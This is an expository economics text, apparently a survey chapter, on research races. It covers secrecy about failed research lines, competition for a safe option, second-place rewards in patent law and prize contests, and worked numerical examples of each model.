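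The weaker firm learns more from its rival's silence, since a fast rival would probably have found something by now. After 36 months, the weaker firm's belief that the discovery is possible has fallen from 17% to 5.6%, and the expected prize on the risky line has dropped from $233 million to $79 million. The safe line offers $87 million, so the weaker firm switches. The stronger firm still puts the chance at 9.4% and stays on the risky line until it learns more.

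A success on the safe line during those first 36 months also reveals that the firm found a dead end on the risky line, because neither firm would otherwise have switched so early. Its rival then leaves the risky line too.

Akcigit and Liu estimate that secrecy raises the average amount of risky research per successful drug from 11 firm-years to 14.9, and the average cost from $382 million to $499 million. Secrecy also wastes 12 to 13% of the joint value the firms could have had. Almost all of this loss comes from firms working on lines that a rival already knows to be dead ends. Switching too early to the safe project accounts for about 1% of the loss or less, but the calculation leaves out what patients lose when a drug arrives later.

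Even if the safe line's prize is only $1 after costs, the firms lose $19.3 million, or 12% of their attainable value. The loss depends on how much the uninformed firm spends on a dead end, and any gain from secrecy, however small, is enough for the informed firm to hide its failure. In practice, a firm with only $1 to gain might well publish its failure for the sake of its reputation, so the calculation is more persuasive when the safe line is worth millions.

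### Paying for reports of failure

A firm can't easily sell its knowledge of a dead end directly to its rival, because the rival has no reason to pay once it has heard which line of research is dead. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a mediator who holds deposits from both firms. A firm that proves it has found a dead end collects a fixed payment from its rival's deposit, and the rival learns the result.

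The payments must meet three conditions. A firm that finds a dead end must prefer reporting it immediately to reporting it later. It must also prefer reporting to leaving the scheme and keeping the dead end secret, and both firms must want to join. There are always payments that meet all three conditions, because sharing failures makes the two firms richer overall.

If the safe line is worth $10 million after costs, the cheapest suitable payments are $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one, and they recover $22 million of joint value. If the safe line is worth only $1, payments of 50 cents and 20 cents are enough to recover the $19.3 million.

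The payment to the weaker firm is much larger than the $1.9 million it would need as compensation for giving up its secret. The stronger firm is tempted to work on the safe line for a while before reporting a dead end, and the large payment is meant to discourage this. If the stronger firm delays, the weaker firm may report first, and the stronger firm then has to pay $4.7 million instead of collecting $1.8 million.

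Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical. The mediator would need to know the firms' success rates, costs and prizes to set the payments. Firms would also have to prove that a line of research was a dead end, which is harder than showing that one experiment failed. And the calculations assume that if a firm unexpectedly left the scheme, its rival wouldn't conclude that the firm had found something.

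A reward for the second finisher on the safe line could also end the secrecy, though Akcigit and Liu don't consider this. A firm hides a dead end because a rival on the safe line would be a threat, but a rival is a threat only below the reaction threshold. In the drug example, working alone on the safe line is worth $22.6 million to the stronger firm and $20.8 million to the weaker one. If an outsider paid the loser on that line $22.6 million (26% of the winner's $87 million), neither firm would be worse off if its rival joined it, so neither would have a reason to hide a dead end. The mediator's scheme needs no outside money, because the firms pay each other.

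## A safe option that only one competitor can hold

In Akcigit and Liu's drug race, both firms could work on the safe line at once, but some safe options have room for only one competitor. Thomas gives the example of two recruits who each try the same kind of job alone, without knowing whether they are skilled enough. Either can ask the manager for help, which guarantees a modest result, but the manager can help only one of them. Firms are in the same position if a market can support only one producer using the established method.

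In her model, each of two players has its own risky project. A good project pays 1 at random times, on average λ times a year, for as long as the player works on it. A bad project never pays. The projects are independent, so a player learns nothing about its own project from the other's success. There is also a single safe place, which pays an amount a per year to whoever occupies it. Both players see every move and every success.

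Because a is smaller than λ, a player that has had a success never wants the safe place again. A player therefore benefits from a rival's success, which ends the competition for that place.

The examples below use λ = 1, a = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.1 (written ρ in this model). With payments in millions of dollars, a project known to be good earns $1 million a year on average and is worth $10 million. The safe place earns $0.5 million a year and is worth $5 million.

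### When to give up a private project

Each player's belief that its project is good falls as the player works without success. The table shows when different decision-makers would give up, and how long that takes from a starting belief of 80%.

| Who decides | Formula for the stopping belief | Stopping belief | Years without success | Chance of giving up on a good project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
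| An impatient player | a/λ | 0.50 | 1.4 | 25% |
| A patient player with no rival | aρ/(λ(ρ + λ − a)) | 0.083 | 3.8 | 2.3% |
| A planner for two equal players | [λ + ρ − √((λ + ρ)² − 4aρ)]/(2λ) | 0.048 | 4.4 | 1.2% |

The first two beliefs come from the same comparisons that a lone laboratory makes in Keller and colleagues' model. At a belief of p, working on the project is worth p million dollars a year to an impatient player. It is worth 6p million to a patient one, because learning that the project is good adds $5 million to the value of a success. Each player stops when the value of working falls to the safe income of $0.5 million a year.

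The planner maximizes the two players' combined earnings. It can send only one of them to the safe place, and in this version the move is final. If both keep working and one succeeds, the other still has the safe place as a fallback. At a belief of 4.8%, that fallback is worth $5 million, while the other player's project without it is worth less than $0.5 million. The planner therefore keeps both players working for about seven months longer than a lone player would.

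### The rush when the move is final

Thomas finds that two equally optimistic players both try to take the safe option at a belief of 50% when they decide for themselves. A lone player with the same belief would find it worthwhile to keep working for more than two more years.

Suppose both planned to move at 10%. The one that failed to get the place would be left with a project worth $1 million, instead of a place worth $5 million. Each would do better to move at 11%, just before its rival, and its rival would then do better to move at 12%. This undercutting continues up to 50%, where the project without a fallback is worth as much as the safe place and the players no longer mind being left out. Above 50%, the project is worth more, so nobody moves.

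A lone player with a belief of 50% has prospects worth $6.79 million, because it can try its project and still fall back on the safe option. With two rivals at the same belief, each has prospects worth $5 million. The rush to claim the safe option eliminates all of the $1.79 million that the fallback was worth, and the players behave as if they were completely impatient.

Players with different beliefs compete less for the safe option. The more pessimistic player takes it, and can wait to do so until the optimist's belief falls to 50%. If they start at 90% and 70%, this happens after 2.2 years, when the pessimist's belief is 21%. If they start at 90% and 40%, there is no rush, because the pessimist reaches 8.3%, the point where a lone player would stop, while the optimist is still at 55% and doesn't want the safe option. In this example, the rush disappears whenever the optimist's odds are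 at least eleven times the pessimist's.

The planner would also send the pessimist to the safe place, so the right player gets it. It just gets it too early.

### Holding the place to make a rival work

A player has another reason to take the safe option if it can later leave it and return to its project. While the player holds the option, its rival must keep working. If the rival succeeds, it will never want the safe option, so the first player can return to its own project with a secure fallback.

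Thomas calculates what this possibility adds to the value of the safe place. If the holder's belief in its own project is p and its belief in the rival's project is q, the extra value is

q·λ/(λ + ρ)·[V₀(p) − a/ρ]

V₀(p) is the value of the holder's prospects if it had no rival, and a/ρ is the value of keeping the safe option forever. The difference is the gain from being able to try its own project again. The factor λ/(λ + ρ) discounts that gain for the time a good project takes to succeed, and q is the probability that the rival's project is good.

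At beliefs of 50%, the extra value is 0.5 × 0.91 × 1.79, or $0.81 million, so holding the place is worth $5.81 million rather than $5 million. Thomas (2021), in *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion*, calls this a strategic option value and finds that it makes the place more attractive than it would be if there were no rival or if the move were final. Thomas (2010), in a working paper of the same title revised in 2014, finds that the shared option has this extra value even if it is itself risky.

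The extra value shrinks as the rival keeps failing, because the rival becomes less likely ever to succeed. A holder whose belief in its own project is above 50% will eventually prefer that project, even though the rival will immediately take the safe option for good. This is unusual in models of this kind, where a player that has given up on an option normally never returns to it.

Whether the move is reversible also affects which player takes the place first. Suppose the optimist starts with a belief of 90% and the pessimist with 55%. By the formulas in the 2011 draft, if the move is final, the pessimist takes the place after 2.2 years, when its belief is 12% and the optimist's is 50%. If the move is reversible, the optimist takes the place about two weeks earlier and holds it for ten months while the pessimist works. If the pessimist has had no success by then, its belief has fallen to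 6% and the players swap.

During those ten months, the player with the much better project does no research. A planner would instead give the safe option to the pessimist first.

The players move earlier than they would if the move were final, but often only slightly. With a safe income of 0.5, as in this example, no player with a belief above 51.4% would take the safe option to make its rival work. With a safe income of 0.8, that limit on belief is 83%, compared with 80% for an impatient player. When the safe income is 0.5, equal rivals rush for the safe option less than five minutes earlier than they would if the move were final.

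How long the holder stays can differ far more. The winner of that rush between equals keeps the place for about 11 years before returning to its project, if its rival has no success in that time. Its belief was only a few millionths above 50%, so even a tiny chance of the rival's success keeps it there. Real competitors don't know their chances that precisely, so the 11 years should not be taken literally.

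Both players still gain when the move is reversible. The one left out may get the place later, and its position is also worth $5.81 million at the time of the rush. The players therefore recover about 45% of the value that the rush would destroy if the move were final.

This calculation assumes that the holder knows when its rival has succeeded. In *Stopping with congestion and private payoffs* (Thomas, 2020), players see each other's moves but not each other's successes, so a player is never certain that its rival has stopped competing for the safe option.

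### When a beaten player gives up a good project

In Thomas's model δ is 1, so the players compete for the safe option but not for rank. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, rewards depend on who succeeds, but each competitor has its own safe project. The following extension, worked out here from the 2011 draft, combines the two kinds of competition.

Once one player has succeeded, every later payment from the other player's project is worth δ instead of 1. The winner's income doesn't change. The projects remain independent, research still has no direct cost, and both players still see each other's successes.

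The winner doesn't want the safe place, so the beaten player can always have it. If the beaten player's project is good, it will earn δλ a year on average. The safe place earns a. The continuation threshold is therefore

δ = a/λ

In the example, this is 0.5. Below it, the beaten player takes the safe place even if it is certain that its own project is good. Above it, the decision depends on its belief. Working on the project is worth p·λ·[δ + (δλ − a)/ρ] a year, and the player should continue as long as this is more than a, which means a belief above

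p = aρ/(λ(δρ + δλ − a))

| δ | Belief needed to continue after a defeat | Value of the beaten player's prospects at a belief of 50% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.79 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.33 |
| 0.75 | 15% | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 31% | 5.10 |
| 0.5 or less | never continues | 5.00 |

At δ = 0.6, the beaten player needs almost four times as strong a belief as at δ = 1, because a good project would earn only $0.1 million a year more than the safe place. That is little reward for the income lost while finding out whether the project is good.

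At the same δ, the race is moderate for an optimistic player and effectively winner-takes-all for a pessimistic one. If δ is 0.75, a player that is 30% confident in its project carries on after a defeat, while one that is 10% confident gives up.

These thresholds depend on several of the assumptions:

- If both players were working on the same underlying discovery, a rival's success would raise the beaten player's belief to 100%, and only the comparison of δ with a/λ would matter.
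- If δ reduced only the beaten player's first payment, a good project would still earn the full $1 million a year after that. Even at δ = 0, the player would continue at any belief above 10%.
- If each success brought a single payment and ended the project, the winner might want the safe place for itself. A beaten player that found the place occupied would have no alternative, and since research costs nothing here, it would continue for any second reward above zero.

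The same thing could happen with a third competitor. If it already held the safe option when one of the others succeeded, the beaten player could not switch to it, so the continuation threshold can fall from 0.5 to zero.

### Whether a small second reward brings the rush forward

When the move to the safe place is final, equal rivals rush at a/λ, whatever δ is. A low δ makes it worse to be beaten, but it doesn't make players leave the race sooner.

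A player who takes the safe place leaves the race for good. The other player can then no longer be beaten, and will receive the full first reward if its project is good. Being left out of the safe place is therefore worth pλ/ρ, and holding it is worth a/ρ. Neither value depends on δ, and the two are equal at p = a/λ.

While both players are still racing and either could be beaten, waiting is better than taking the safe place at any belief above 50%. If a player waits and its rival succeeds, the player can still take the safe place, because the winner doesn't want it. Its beaten value is therefore at least a/ρ, which is all it would have got by moving earlier. If the rival takes the place first, the player's project is worth at least as much as the place, as long as its belief is 50% or higher. While it waits, the player earns at least as much on average as the safe place pays, and it may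 succeed.

Below 50%, each player wants to move just before the other, for the same reason as in the original model. The exit points for players with unequal beliefs don't change either. A pessimist that faces no competition for the safe place leaves at 8.3%, where a beaten player would take it at any δ.

The value of the race depends on δ. For two players who each have a belief of 80%, it is $8.37 million at δ = 1, $7.68 million at δ = 0.75, and $7.13 million at any δ up to 0.5. In every case, though, they rush after 1.4 years of work without success.

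At that starting belief, the reaction threshold is a δ of about 0.95. It is below 1 because a rival's success also gives the player a secure fallback. But in this model each player already works full time until it leaves, so the threshold doesn't change how hard anyone works.

If players can leave the safe place again, δ does matter before anyone succeeds. The holder hopes that its rival will succeed, but that success would also reduce the value of the holder's own project. In the formula for the extra value, the beaten value L(p) therefore replaces V₀(p):

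q·λ/(λ + ρ)·[L(p) − a/ρ]

When δ is at or below a/λ, a beaten player always stays in the safe place, so L(p) equals a/ρ and the extra value is zero.

| δ | Extra value of the place at beliefs of 50% ($ million) | Highest belief at which a player takes the place to make its rival work | How long the winner of a rush between equals holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 51.4% | 11 years |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 51.0% | 14 years |
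| 0.75 | 0.30 | 50.5% | 21 years |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 50.1% | 40 years |
| 0.5 or less | 0 | none | permanently |

A player with a belief above 50% then has no reason to take the place, even for a short time. It would give up a better income and let its rival try to win first. If the rival failed, the player would return to its project and the rival would take the place. The player could have had that position without moving. At 50%, equal rivals still rush for the place, and the one that gets it never leaves, so the outcome is the same as when the move is final.

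Holding times are longer at lower δ for a different reason. When holding the place is worth less, being left out for a few years is not bad enough to start a rush, so players wait until their beliefs are even closer to 50%. At that point the holder is almost indifferent between the place and its project, so it stays longer.

A low second reward therefore removes the reason to stay in the safe place temporarily, but the players still rush to take it. Preventing the rush would require changing the competition for the place, for instance by making room for both players. Each would then work until its belief fell to 8.3%, as long as δ was 1.

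### When competitors cannot see that they have been beaten

A beaten player in the extended model learns of its defeat immediately and can compare δ with its alternative. In practice, a firm may spend months preparing a product before it learns that a rival has already started production. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) studies two firms in this position.

Each firm pays for research to find out whether a product is worth making. It can stop at any time and either launch the product, which is risky, or abandon it for a safe alternative. Both firms can choose the safe alternative, so if they rush, it is towards the risky option. Research may produce proof that the product works or proof that it doesn't. Bad news comes faster than good news, so a firm becomes more optimistic while it finds nothing. Neither firm can see what the other has learned or done.

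Bai separates two cases, depending on whether being second with a good product is worth more or less than the safe alternative. If s is the value of the safe alternative as a fraction of the first reward, the cases divide at δ = s. This matches the continuation threshold, a/λ, which is also the safe reward divided by the first reward from a good project.

When δ is below s, a firm can lose by launching a product that it knows to be good, because its rival may have launched already. The longer it has been doing research, the more likely this is. There is an equilibrium in which each firm launches immediately if it finds proof that the product works, but abandons it if it has found nothing after a time T. If h is the yearly rate at which proof arrives for a good product,

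T = (1/h)·ln[(1 − δ)/(s − δ)]

If s = 0.5, h = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, T is 2.2 years. By then, there is a two-thirds chance that a rival with a good product has launched it. Launching a good product therefore has a one-third chance of bringing the first reward and otherwise brings a quarter of it, for an average of 0.5. The safe alternative is worth the same, so further research is pointless even if it would prove that the product works.

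The firms stop after 1.4 years with no second reward and after 3.6 years at δ = 0.4. The stopping time T grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. T doesn't depend on how optimistic the firms were at the start, although this equilibrium exists only for intermediate starting beliefs.

The firms end this research more confident in the product than when they started, but they abandon it because, if the product is good, a rival has probably launched it already.

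When δ is above s, proof that the product works is always a reason to launch it. A firm without proof also eventually becomes confident enough to launch, and now it wants to launch before its rival. If it planned to launch on a known date, the rival would launch just before then. Bai finds an equilibrium in which the firms do research for a while and then launch at random times, so neither can reliably launch before the other.

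Being first is then partly bad news, because a rival with proof that the product doesn't work would have dropped out. A firm is therefore more likely to be first if the product is bad than if it is good. This "winner's curse" is another reason the firms can't both wait until a fixed date and then launch.

Suppose again that s is 0.5 and δ is 0.8. Firms that launch together receive 0.9 each. An unsuccessful product pays the first firm nothing and causes later firms a small loss. Bad news arrives at a rate of 0.8 a year if the product is bad, good news arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year if it is good, and research costs almost nothing. Bai's formulas then imply that the equilibrium with research exists only if the firms initially put the probability that the product is good below 80%. If δ is 0.7, the limit falls to 73%. If δ is 0.8 but there are five firms instead of two, the limit is 50%.

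A lone firm with such cheap research would continue until it was almost certain. A firm with a rival must also weigh the risk of being beaten while it continues, and that risk remains even when the research is free.

In the two-firm example at δ = 0.8, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms launch without any research if their starting belief is at least 60%. Each firm expects the other to launch immediately, so researching first would mean coming second. Between 60% and 80%, the same firms with the same rewards may therefore either investigate the product carefully or launch it without research, depending on what they expect of each other.

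A higher δ makes research easier to sustain in both of Bai's cases. Below s, it keeps research worthwhile for longer, and above s, it widens the range of beliefs at which firms investigate before launching. By contrast, δ had no effect on when the players gave up in the model with one safe place and a final move, because a player that stays after the other has left is certain to be first. Bai's firms can never be certain of that, so the second reward affects their decisions from the start.

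Letting each firm see when the other launches or drops out would not necessarily help. In an extension of the model that allows this, Bai finds that firms may still launch at random times, partly because a random launch reveals less about what the firm has learned.

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that receive separate signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. If the firms are equal and the winner takes everything, the race uses up the whole profit, however much of their information becomes public. If some firms' signals are more public than others', a policy promoting disclosure by everyone can make matters worse, especially when competition is severe. In Akcigit and Liu's model, by contrast, firms gained by sharing their dead ends.

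## Whether patent law and prize-givers should reward the second finisher

Competitors in the earlier models take δ as given, but lawmakers, courts and prize-givers can change it, and their aims differ from the competitors'. The split Stewart derived maximises the firms' profits, leaving out what buyers pay and how badly a sponsor wants the discovery.

### How the law sets the second reward

Two inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time. Shapiro (2005), in *Prior User Rights*, notes that Swan and Edison both invented the light bulb, and that Bell and Gray both invented the telephone. This is also common with minor improvements. Under the American rule he describes, the first to invent gets the patent and later inventors get nothing, even if they worked independently, so δ is zero.

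Copyright and trade-secret law forbid copying but, unlike patent law, allow a second inventor to sell what it created on its own. Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, doubt that both rules can be right and argue for extending the more lenient one to patents. A firm sued for infringement could then defend itself by proving that it made the invention independently.

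Judges may have originally rejected independent invention as a defence because anyone can read a published patent and then pretend to have reinvented its contents. Software companies have since found a way to prove independence by having engineers work in a monitored "clean room" without access to the rival's work.

Two other proposals limit the defence in time. In *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, Vermont (2006) would allow it only to inventors who finish before they receive notice of the first invention. In *Runner-Up Patents*, Henry would let later inventors share the patent if they succeed within a fixed period after the first. Lawmakers could set that period anywhere from zero, which gives an ordinary exclusive patent, to unlimited, which gives the full defence.

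Before these proposals, de Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989) argued in *The case for permissive patents* that paying several finishers is feasible and desirable. They added that even abolishing patents might be an improvement, because late finishers would earn more.

### How a threat of reinvention lowers prices

Maurer and Scotchmer's main argument holds even if nobody invents the product twice. Suppose a monopoly on a new product is worth $100 million, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and any firm can reinvent the product for $30 million. A second seller would earn $44 million, so some firm would enter the market if the defence were in place.

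The patent holder can deter reinvention by licensing a competitor first. The extra competition lowers the price until another entrant could not recover the $30 million cost of reinvention. By Maurer and Scotchmer's formulas, one licensee is enough. The patent holder collects the licensee's profits through a fee and earns $93 million instead of $100 million, while the markup over production cost falls by 27%. If reinvention cost only $10 million, the patent holder would need four licensees and would earn $60 million, and the markup would fall by 63%.

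For this to work, reinvention must cost about as much as the original research. If a rival could do it for $1 million, the patent holder would need 17 licensees to keep that rival out and would earn only $20 million. That wouldn't repay research that cost $30 million, so the defence must exclude copying.

The case for rewarding the second finisher also depends on whether the first success makes the second easier. Maurer and Scotchmer concede that news of the atomic bomb was valuable because it showed that such a bomb was possible. They think this is rare. Usually everybody knows that the product can be made, and the difficulty is to avoid approaches that won't work and to finish on time and within budget.

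The argument also holds only if there are many potential entrants. If only one other firm could reinvent the product, the patent holder could license that firm on terms that kept the price high, because no third firm would threaten to enter. Ottoz and Cugno extend the analysis to this case in *The independent invention defence in a Cournot duopoly model*.

Maurer and Scotchmer also consider a race in which each firm that enters pays $10 million for research and is sure to succeed. An exclusive patent worth $100 million attracts ten firms, and their research spending uses up the whole profit. If every firm that completes the research may sell, only five enter, because a sixth would lose money. Research spending halves, and competition cuts the markup by two thirds.

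This version of the argument assumes that ten firms would make the discovery no sooner than five would. Maurer and Scotchmer warn that the defence could slow invention too much if larger rewards speed it up.

### The defence in a race that takes time

The worked example from the earlier sections can include that delay. Two firms race, r is 0.1 a year, research at rate x costs x²/2 a year, and a permanent monopoly is worth 1. If both firms sell, each earns 44% of a monopolist's profits. The loser cannot copy the winner, so it must finish its own project. The table compares an exclusive patent, a runner-up patent with a two-year period, and an unlimited defence. All values are discounted to the start of the race.

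| Rule | Average wait for the first product (years) | Second product | Value to the two firms | Value to buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive patent | 0.72 | never | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Two-year period | 1.1 | 52% chance | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited defence | 1.6 | 4.7 years later on average | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.26 |

The unlimited defence more than doubles the wait for the first product, but buyers gain more from the second seller than they lose from the delay. The loser spends 0.06 on continued research, but the two firms' total research spending still falls from 0.32 to 0.20 because they put less effort into the race at the start.

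This agrees with Henry, who finds that the benefits of competition outweigh the weaker research incentives under "very general conditions". In the example, the time limit also helps by making the beaten firm work faster before its chance expires. The firm has a 52% chance of succeeding within two years, compared with 35% under the unlimited defence.

A rule like Vermont's would leave the loser with less. Once the beaten firm is notified, it has no reason to continue its research, which avoids duplication but also gives buyers fewer second products. Vermont accepts that the defence weakens the incentive to make inventions that several inventors are likely to reach, but argues that enough incentive would remain.

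### The reply in favour of exclusive patents

Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, object that sharing the reward may turn the race into a waiting game and may encourage wasteful spending on duplicate research. In a model that includes both effects, they find winner-takes-all better in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

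The unlimited defence doesn't cause a waiting game in the worked example, where the beaten value is 0.23 and the racing value 0.30. But if courts applied the defence so loosely that a loser could copy at once, copying would be free and instant, as in Reinganum's case, and the first product would take an average of 3.5 years to arrive.

Even without a waiting game, the loser's reward weakens the incentive to win. In *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently*, Denicolò and Franzoni (2011) correct a test that economists associate with Louis Kaplow to account for this "consolation prize", which a loser receives when the winner's rights are not exclusive. The test compares the harm that each form of protection does to society through high prices with the incentive it gives inventors.

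In the worked example, the correction makes an exclusive patent the cheaper way to pay inventors, because a firm races for the difference between winning and losing. Under the unlimited defence, winning is worth 0.62 and losing 0.23, a difference of 0.39, and high prices cost society 0.31. That is 0.79 for every 1 of difference, compared with 0.50 under an exclusive patent. Without the correction, competition would seem cheaper, since two competing sellers cost society 0.25 in lost sales for every 1 of their combined profit, while a monopoly costs it 0.50 for every 1 of profit.

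If lawmakers can choose how long a patent lasts, they can slow the race with less loss of value. An exclusive patent of about six years makes the two firms work exactly as fast as permanent protection with the unlimited defence does, but anyone can sell the product at cost once the patent expires. The total value is 1.40, compared with 1.26 under the defence.

The comparison is fairer if protection is shorter under both rules. The next table shows this case, assuming for simplicity that protection has the same chance of ending each year.

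| Length of protection | Total with an exclusive patent | Total with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| Worth as much as 20 years | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Best for each rule (worth about 4 years) | 1.42 | 1.39 |

The independent-invention defence is clearly better than an exclusive patent when protection lasts too long, and slightly worse when lawmakers get the length right. Since one patent term has to cover inventions with very different costs, many patents will last longer than they need to, and the defence helps in those cases.

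Two other things decide the comparison in this example:

- **The cost of research.** With permanent protection, the defence loses its advantage if research costs about 14 times as much. The first discovery then takes years, so slowing it down further is expensive.
- **How hard the two sellers compete.** If they keep the price at the monopoly level, the second product does nothing for buyers. The defence then gives a total of 1.09, hardly better than the 1.07 of an exclusive patent.

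These figures leave out court costs and false claims of independent invention, both of which count against the defence. They also leave out firms other than the original two, which might reinvent the product or threaten to, as in Maurer and Scotchmer's licensing argument. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues also found that winner-takes-all is sometimes, but not always, the best rule.

### A shared prize with hidden results

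Unlike patent law, a prize-giver can keep the results secret until the contest ends. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study a sponsor who has a fixed prize and gains nothing from a second success. Nobody knows whether the innovation is possible. The sponsor decides how to share the prize among those who succeed and what to tell contestants about each other's results.

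Halac and colleagues show that a sponsor can do better by sharing the prize and keeping successes secret than by announcing every success and giving the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. Neither change helps the sponsor on its own, because sharing reduces the reward for success and secrecy makes contestants fear that somebody has already won.

In a small example based on their two-period model, two contestants compete for a $1 million prize. The innovation has a 50% chance of being possible. If it is, a contestant who works for one period has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each period of work costs $102,000. Both contestants work in the first period, and the table shows what a contestant who has failed can then expect to gain from working in the second. The figures for public results apply when the other contestant has failed too.

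| | Results public | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes the whole prize | $75,000 | $62,500 |
| All who succeed share equally | $75,000 | $104,000 |

Only the last figure exceeds the cost of $102,000. The reasons are as follows.

1. When results are public and both contestants have failed, they put the chance that the innovation is possible at only 20%. Another period of work then has a 10% chance of succeeding. The expected reward for a success is $750,000, because the contestants split the prize if they succeed together. The work is therefore worth $75,000. Even a contestant working alone would expect only $100,000, so both stop.
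2. Hiding the results keeps each contestant more hopeful, since it knows only about its own failure and puts the chance at 33%. But there is a one-in-six chance that the other has already succeeded. If the winner takes everything, further work is worthless in that case, and the expected gain drops to $62,500.
3. Sharing the prize while results are public doesn't help either. It encourages extra work only after somebody has succeeded, when the sponsor no longer needs it.
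4. If the sponsor hides the results and shares the prize, the one-in-six case becomes attractive. The other's success would mean that the innovation is certainly possible, so the contestant would have a 50% chance of earning $500,000. Averaging that $250,000 with the $75,000 of the other case gives about $104,000.

Both contestants therefore keep working, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 37.5% to 46.9%. Each continues because the other may have succeeded, but the sponsor benefits from that extra work only if the other has failed.

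Contestants in the shared contest also spend $153,000 more on average, partly on second successes that nobody needs. For society, the extra chance of success justifies that cost only if the innovation is worth more than about $1.6 million, so the prize must be well below the innovation's value for sharing to be worthwhile. Halac and colleagues think such a gap is likely for medical innovations and scientific discoveries. A sponsor who could offer the innovation's full value as a prize would do best with a public winner-takes-all contest.

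In their full model, contestants can work at any moment until a deadline. With two contestants, the hidden shared contest is better for the sponsor exactly when

λw/2 > c

Here w is the prize, λ is a contestant's success rate if the innovation is possible, and c is the cost of work per unit of time. A contestant must be willing to continue even if it knows that the other has succeeded and that it can win at most half the prize. With N contestants, λw/N > c is sufficient. If λw/2 < c, the public winner-takes-all contest is better for any number of contestants.

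Between these limits, the best contest can combine both designs. Until a set date, the sponsor announces results and offers the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. If nobody has succeeded by then, the sponsor hides later results and shares the prize. The switch comes late because hiding failures helps most once contestants have become pessimistic.

Sharing the prize can also make it useful to have more contestants. In a public winner-takes-all contest, the number of contestants doesn't affect the chance of success, because they stop at the same level of confidence in the project however many there are. In one of Halac and colleagues' examples of a hidden shared contest, the chance rises from 87.5% with one contestant to 89.9% with four, and then declines slightly.

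The advantage of secrecy comes entirely from learning. If everyone knew that the innovation was possible, or if each contestant's project could work or fail independently of the others', the sponsor could do no better than the public winner-takes-all contest. The sponsor must also be able to keep the secret. When λw/N exceeds c, a successful contestant has no reason to announce its success, because the news would make the others work more instead of discouraging them.

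### A second prize against excessive gambling

Rewarding the second finisher can also affect which method competitors choose. *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (Suzuki, 2010) models two contestants who each choose between a safe method and a risky one. Each knows its own completion time with the safe method but not its rival's. The risky method may be much faster or much slower. Suzuki compares this to the race to sequence the human genome, in which the National Institutes of Health used an established method and the company Celera tried a new one.

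Under winner-takes-all, a contestant of middling ability gambles on a risky method, because a more able rival would probably finish first if both used the safe one. This can help the sponsor if only one contestant gambles, since the other may still solve the problem safely. If both gamble on a difficult problem, it may go unsolved for a long time.

For example, suppose a contestant could solve a problem safely in two years, but its rival has an 80% chance of finishing sooner. A risky method has a 25% chance of producing a solution in six months, before the rival can finish. Otherwise it takes ten years, and the rival is sure to win. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the safe method is worth 16% of the whole prize to the contestant and the risky one 24%. If the rival chose the risky method for the same reason, there would be a 56% chance that neither had a solution for ten years.

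The sponsor can also set aside part of the prize for whoever finishes second, paid when that contestant finishes. This favours the safe method, because a contestant using it would collect the second prize after two years instead of ten. In the example, the contestant switches to the safe method once the second prize exceeds 16% of the total, where δ is about 0.2. Suzuki proves that if the problem is hard enough, some second prize between zero and half the total produces the best mix of methods for a sponsor who wants a fast solution on average. A sponsor who wants only to limit the longest possible wait should make the two prizes nearly equal. If the risky method is likely to work quickly, both contestants should use it, and no second prize is needed.

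A second prize can also reduce contestants' effort when they have other work to do. An able contestant may be nearly sure of winning without concentrating on the problem, and a slower one may be content to finish late. Suzuki proposes a deadline after which nobody receives anything. This works if a contestant who doesn't concentrate on the problem is unlikely to finish in time and the other work pays little. Without a deadline, sufficiently patient contestants may not make the effort at all.

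Suzuki's real example of a second prize is the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $20 million to the first private team to land a spacecraft on the Moon and $5 million to the second. The second prize was a quarter of the first (δ = 0.25). This is close to the ratio in the earlier example, but only by coincidence, because the right ratio depends on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the contestants.

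Some sponsors want competitors to take more risks. Graff Zivin and Lyons, in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran a field experiment with a large life sciences company. A winner-takes-all prize produced significantly more novel innovations than the same sum shared among the ten best entries, and the effect was much larger for teams than for individuals. The result fits Suzuki's view that sharing makes competitors more cautious, but it doesn't show whether a second prize would help when the sponsor only wants a problem solved soon.

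### When firms should have to disclose failures

In the model by Halac and colleagues, the sponsor hides failures because news of them discourages work that the sponsor wants. A regulator may want failures disclosed, since the news can stop a rival from investing in something that doesn't work. The World Health Organization said in 2015 that researchers have a duty to publish the results of clinical trials, including negative ones. In the model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, whether requiring disclosure helps depends on the second finisher's reward.

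The firms in this model wait for bad news about a shared project and grow more confident the longer none arrives. If the firms are equal and the winner takes everything, more disclosure lets them learn faster, but they also invest sooner, so the chance that one of them invests in a bad project stays the same. A regulator who worries more than the firms do about bad investments would prefer secrecy, because secrecy delays investment.

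Disclosure matters when the firms differ and the second finisher gets a reward. A firm that discloses a smaller proportion of its failures than its rival learns more from the rival than the rival learns from it. The more open firm takes longer to become confident enough to invest, so the secretive firm can safely wait during that time and use what it learns. This advantage creates a profit that doesn't exist in a race between equals.

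The advantage is largest if, by the time the firms start to invest, each would have had a 50% chance of discovering by itself that a bad project was bad. If they invest earlier, there has been too little news to learn from. If they invest later, each firm would probably have found the problem without its rival's help. More disclosure by both firms makes them invest earlier, and a larger second reward makes them invest later, so the amount of disclosure that brings them closest to the best time depends on the second reward.

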